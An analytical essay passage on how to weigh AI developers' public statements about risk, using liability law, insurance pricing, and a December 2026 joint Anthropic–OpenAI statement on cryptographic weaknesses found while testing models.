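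Under Rule 10b-5, a US federal securities regulation, a company may not tell investors something false about an important fact, or leave out such a fact if doing so makes its other statements misleading. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) the US Supreme Court ruled that this part of the rule doesn't cover pure silence. The rules for a share prospectus are stricter. Investors can sue if it omits a required fact, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

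In both cases the fact must matter to a reasonable investor, so a harm to strangers that never costs the company anything may not qualify.

### Who would pay for a catastrophe

A developer's position on liability is also evidence about what it believes. If a company calls a catastrophe very unlikely but asks for a legal limit on its liability, critics can ask why it needs one. But wanting a limit doesn't prove that the company is insincere, as the reactor builders' argument for the Price-Anderson Act showed.

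An offer to accept full liability would be more informative than a risk statement, because the more dangerous a company thinks its product is, the more it should expect the offer to cost. But even that offer would cost less than it seems to, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a company worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a tenth of it.

As of December 2026, SB 53 lets the attorney general seek fines, but it doesn't compensate victims. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. The lobbying shows what the industry wanted to avoid, but not how likely any one company thought a catastrophe was. People harmed by AI still depend mainly on general laws, such as those on negligence and defective products.

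Insurers can provide a separate estimate, because they lose money if they set the price too low. An insurer that charges $2 million a year for $100 million of cover must expect to pay the full sum no more than once in 50 years on average. An insurer might exaggerate a danger to charge more, but a competitor could then undercut it. The price doesn't measure losses larger than the cover. By August 2026 cyber insurers were adapting their policies to AI agents that go rogue, according to a headline in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). The new policies' exclusions would be the most useful details, because they are the risks that the insurer won't cover at the price offered.

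### The cryptography statement of 5 December 2026

Cryptography keeps bank transfers, passwords and private messages secret by relying on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were not "an immediate threat to the public" and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies did not name any algorithms and withheld their methods.

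The statement was partly an attempt to calm people. Cryptocurrency prices had plunged after a week of confusing warnings, and the companies and the US government issued coordinated statements to ease fears, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The title quotes a US official, who also said people didn't need to hoard food. Because the companies wanted to prevent panic, they would probably have offered reassurance whether the danger was small or moderate, though that doesn't make the reassurance false.

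Both companies also moved up their own systems' switch to post-quantum cryptography, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Such work is expensive, which makes their warning more credible, but it doesn't support the reassurance. The warning also makes their models look good, since finding flaws that human mathematicians had missed is impressive.

The government told different audiences different things. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners of America's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" their switch. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that the discoveries, together with quantum computing, presented "a significant threat". The same day the NSA and two other agencies told the public there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

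Both messages can be true. A spy can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later, and the NSA said adversaries were already collecting it. A shopper's card number will be worth little in ten years, but a secret agent's name may still be valuable. The official wording also does not rule out an immediate threat to a few targets.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre came closest to providing an outside check. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. Whitehouse also left Britain's deadline for switching its highest-priority systems at the end of 2030, which is consistent with his assessment of the threat.

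The British agency's confirmation is useful because the agency doesn't sell AI models. But it learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and the American agencies had reached their own assessment in consultation with the companies. With the illustrative rates for a developer's reassurance, three independent reassurances would lower a 20 per cent probability of high risk to about 9 per cent, while the same reassurance repeated three times would lower it only to 16 per cent. The right figure is probably between the two, because the British agency may have checked some of the work itself.

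A mathematician with access can check whether an attack works and how much computing power it needs. Nobody can rule out that a foreign laboratory or intelligence agency has found the same attack, and the companies acknowledged that laboratories outside the United States were also doing research. The British confirmation is therefore stronger evidence that the weaknesses exist than that the public is safe from them.

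Anthropic's earlier publications make its silence more informative. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two other attacks in detail. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. Four months later, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on post-quantum cryptography that independent cryptographers judged impractical. The company published these attacks when attackers had little to gain from them, so its decision to withhold the new methods suggests that they could be useful to attackers. The government's role in deciding what to disclose may also explain the difference.

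The statement is imprecise. The companies didn't say how long "immediate" lasts. They said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly" but withheld the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't check how promptly they acted.

No public record shows that either company privately thinks the threat is nearer than it said. On the present evidence, the companies are withholding information, as they openly acknowledge, and not strategically understating the threat.

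### When secrecy protects the public

Publishing a working attack before people can replace the vulnerable software would help criminals more than anyone else. Security researchers often give the people who can fix a flaw time to do so before they describe it publicly. A reader who treated every redaction as a sign of guilt would penalise companies for behaving responsibly.

One way to judge such secrecy is to ask how disclosure would do harm. An attacker could use a method for breaking encryption, but nobody could have used the Atomic Energy Commission's casualty estimate to cause a reactor accident. The agency therefore mainly had to fear how people would react to the estimate.

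By this test, the companies have a stronger case for hiding their methods than for hiding which algorithms are weak. Hiding the names may slow attackers, but it also leaves people guessing which systems to fix first. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects security experts' guesses. One expert inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery affected 256-bit elliptic curves, which many websites use. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that the older RSA method was affected too. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the answer have had to promise secrecy. He warns that a rushed upgrade could take important systems offline.

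Outsiders may eventually be able to verify some of what the companies withheld. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains that a complete attack is easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret key. An attack that only speeds up codebreaking is harder to check. Even with a computer-checked proof, an expert has to confirm that it proves the right statement.

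The companies could also make their claims easier to check later without revealing their findings now. They could publish a digital fingerprint of the document containing those findings, a short code that would change if anyone altered the document. Once they released the document, readers could confirm that it was the one the companies had in December 2026 and compare it with the reassurance they gave then.

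### Where the tobacco comparison fails

AI developers often announce dangers without being forced to, whereas cigarette companies spent decades denying a danger that their own scientists had acknowledged. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Insurance Journal reports that the day before, OpenAI had said in a report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. No cigarette maker in the 1960s published anything comparable about its own conduct.

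The two admissions deserve different weight. The open letter was mainly about what attackers would do, and some of the companies that signed it sell protection against attacks. In its report, OpenAI described its own failure, which gave possible plaintiffs something to quote. But if California's allegation about the undisclosed incidents is true, the company was frank about one accident and much less frank about dozens of others. A developer that is generally willing to warn about risks may still not disclose a particular harm.

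Readers can also be too distrustful. If they dismiss every warning as marketing and every reassurance as a lie, a developer gains nothing by telling the truth. Even an honest company would have less reason to pay for outside checks or publish embarrassing results, and readers would lose the evidence they need to tell honest companies from dishonest ones.
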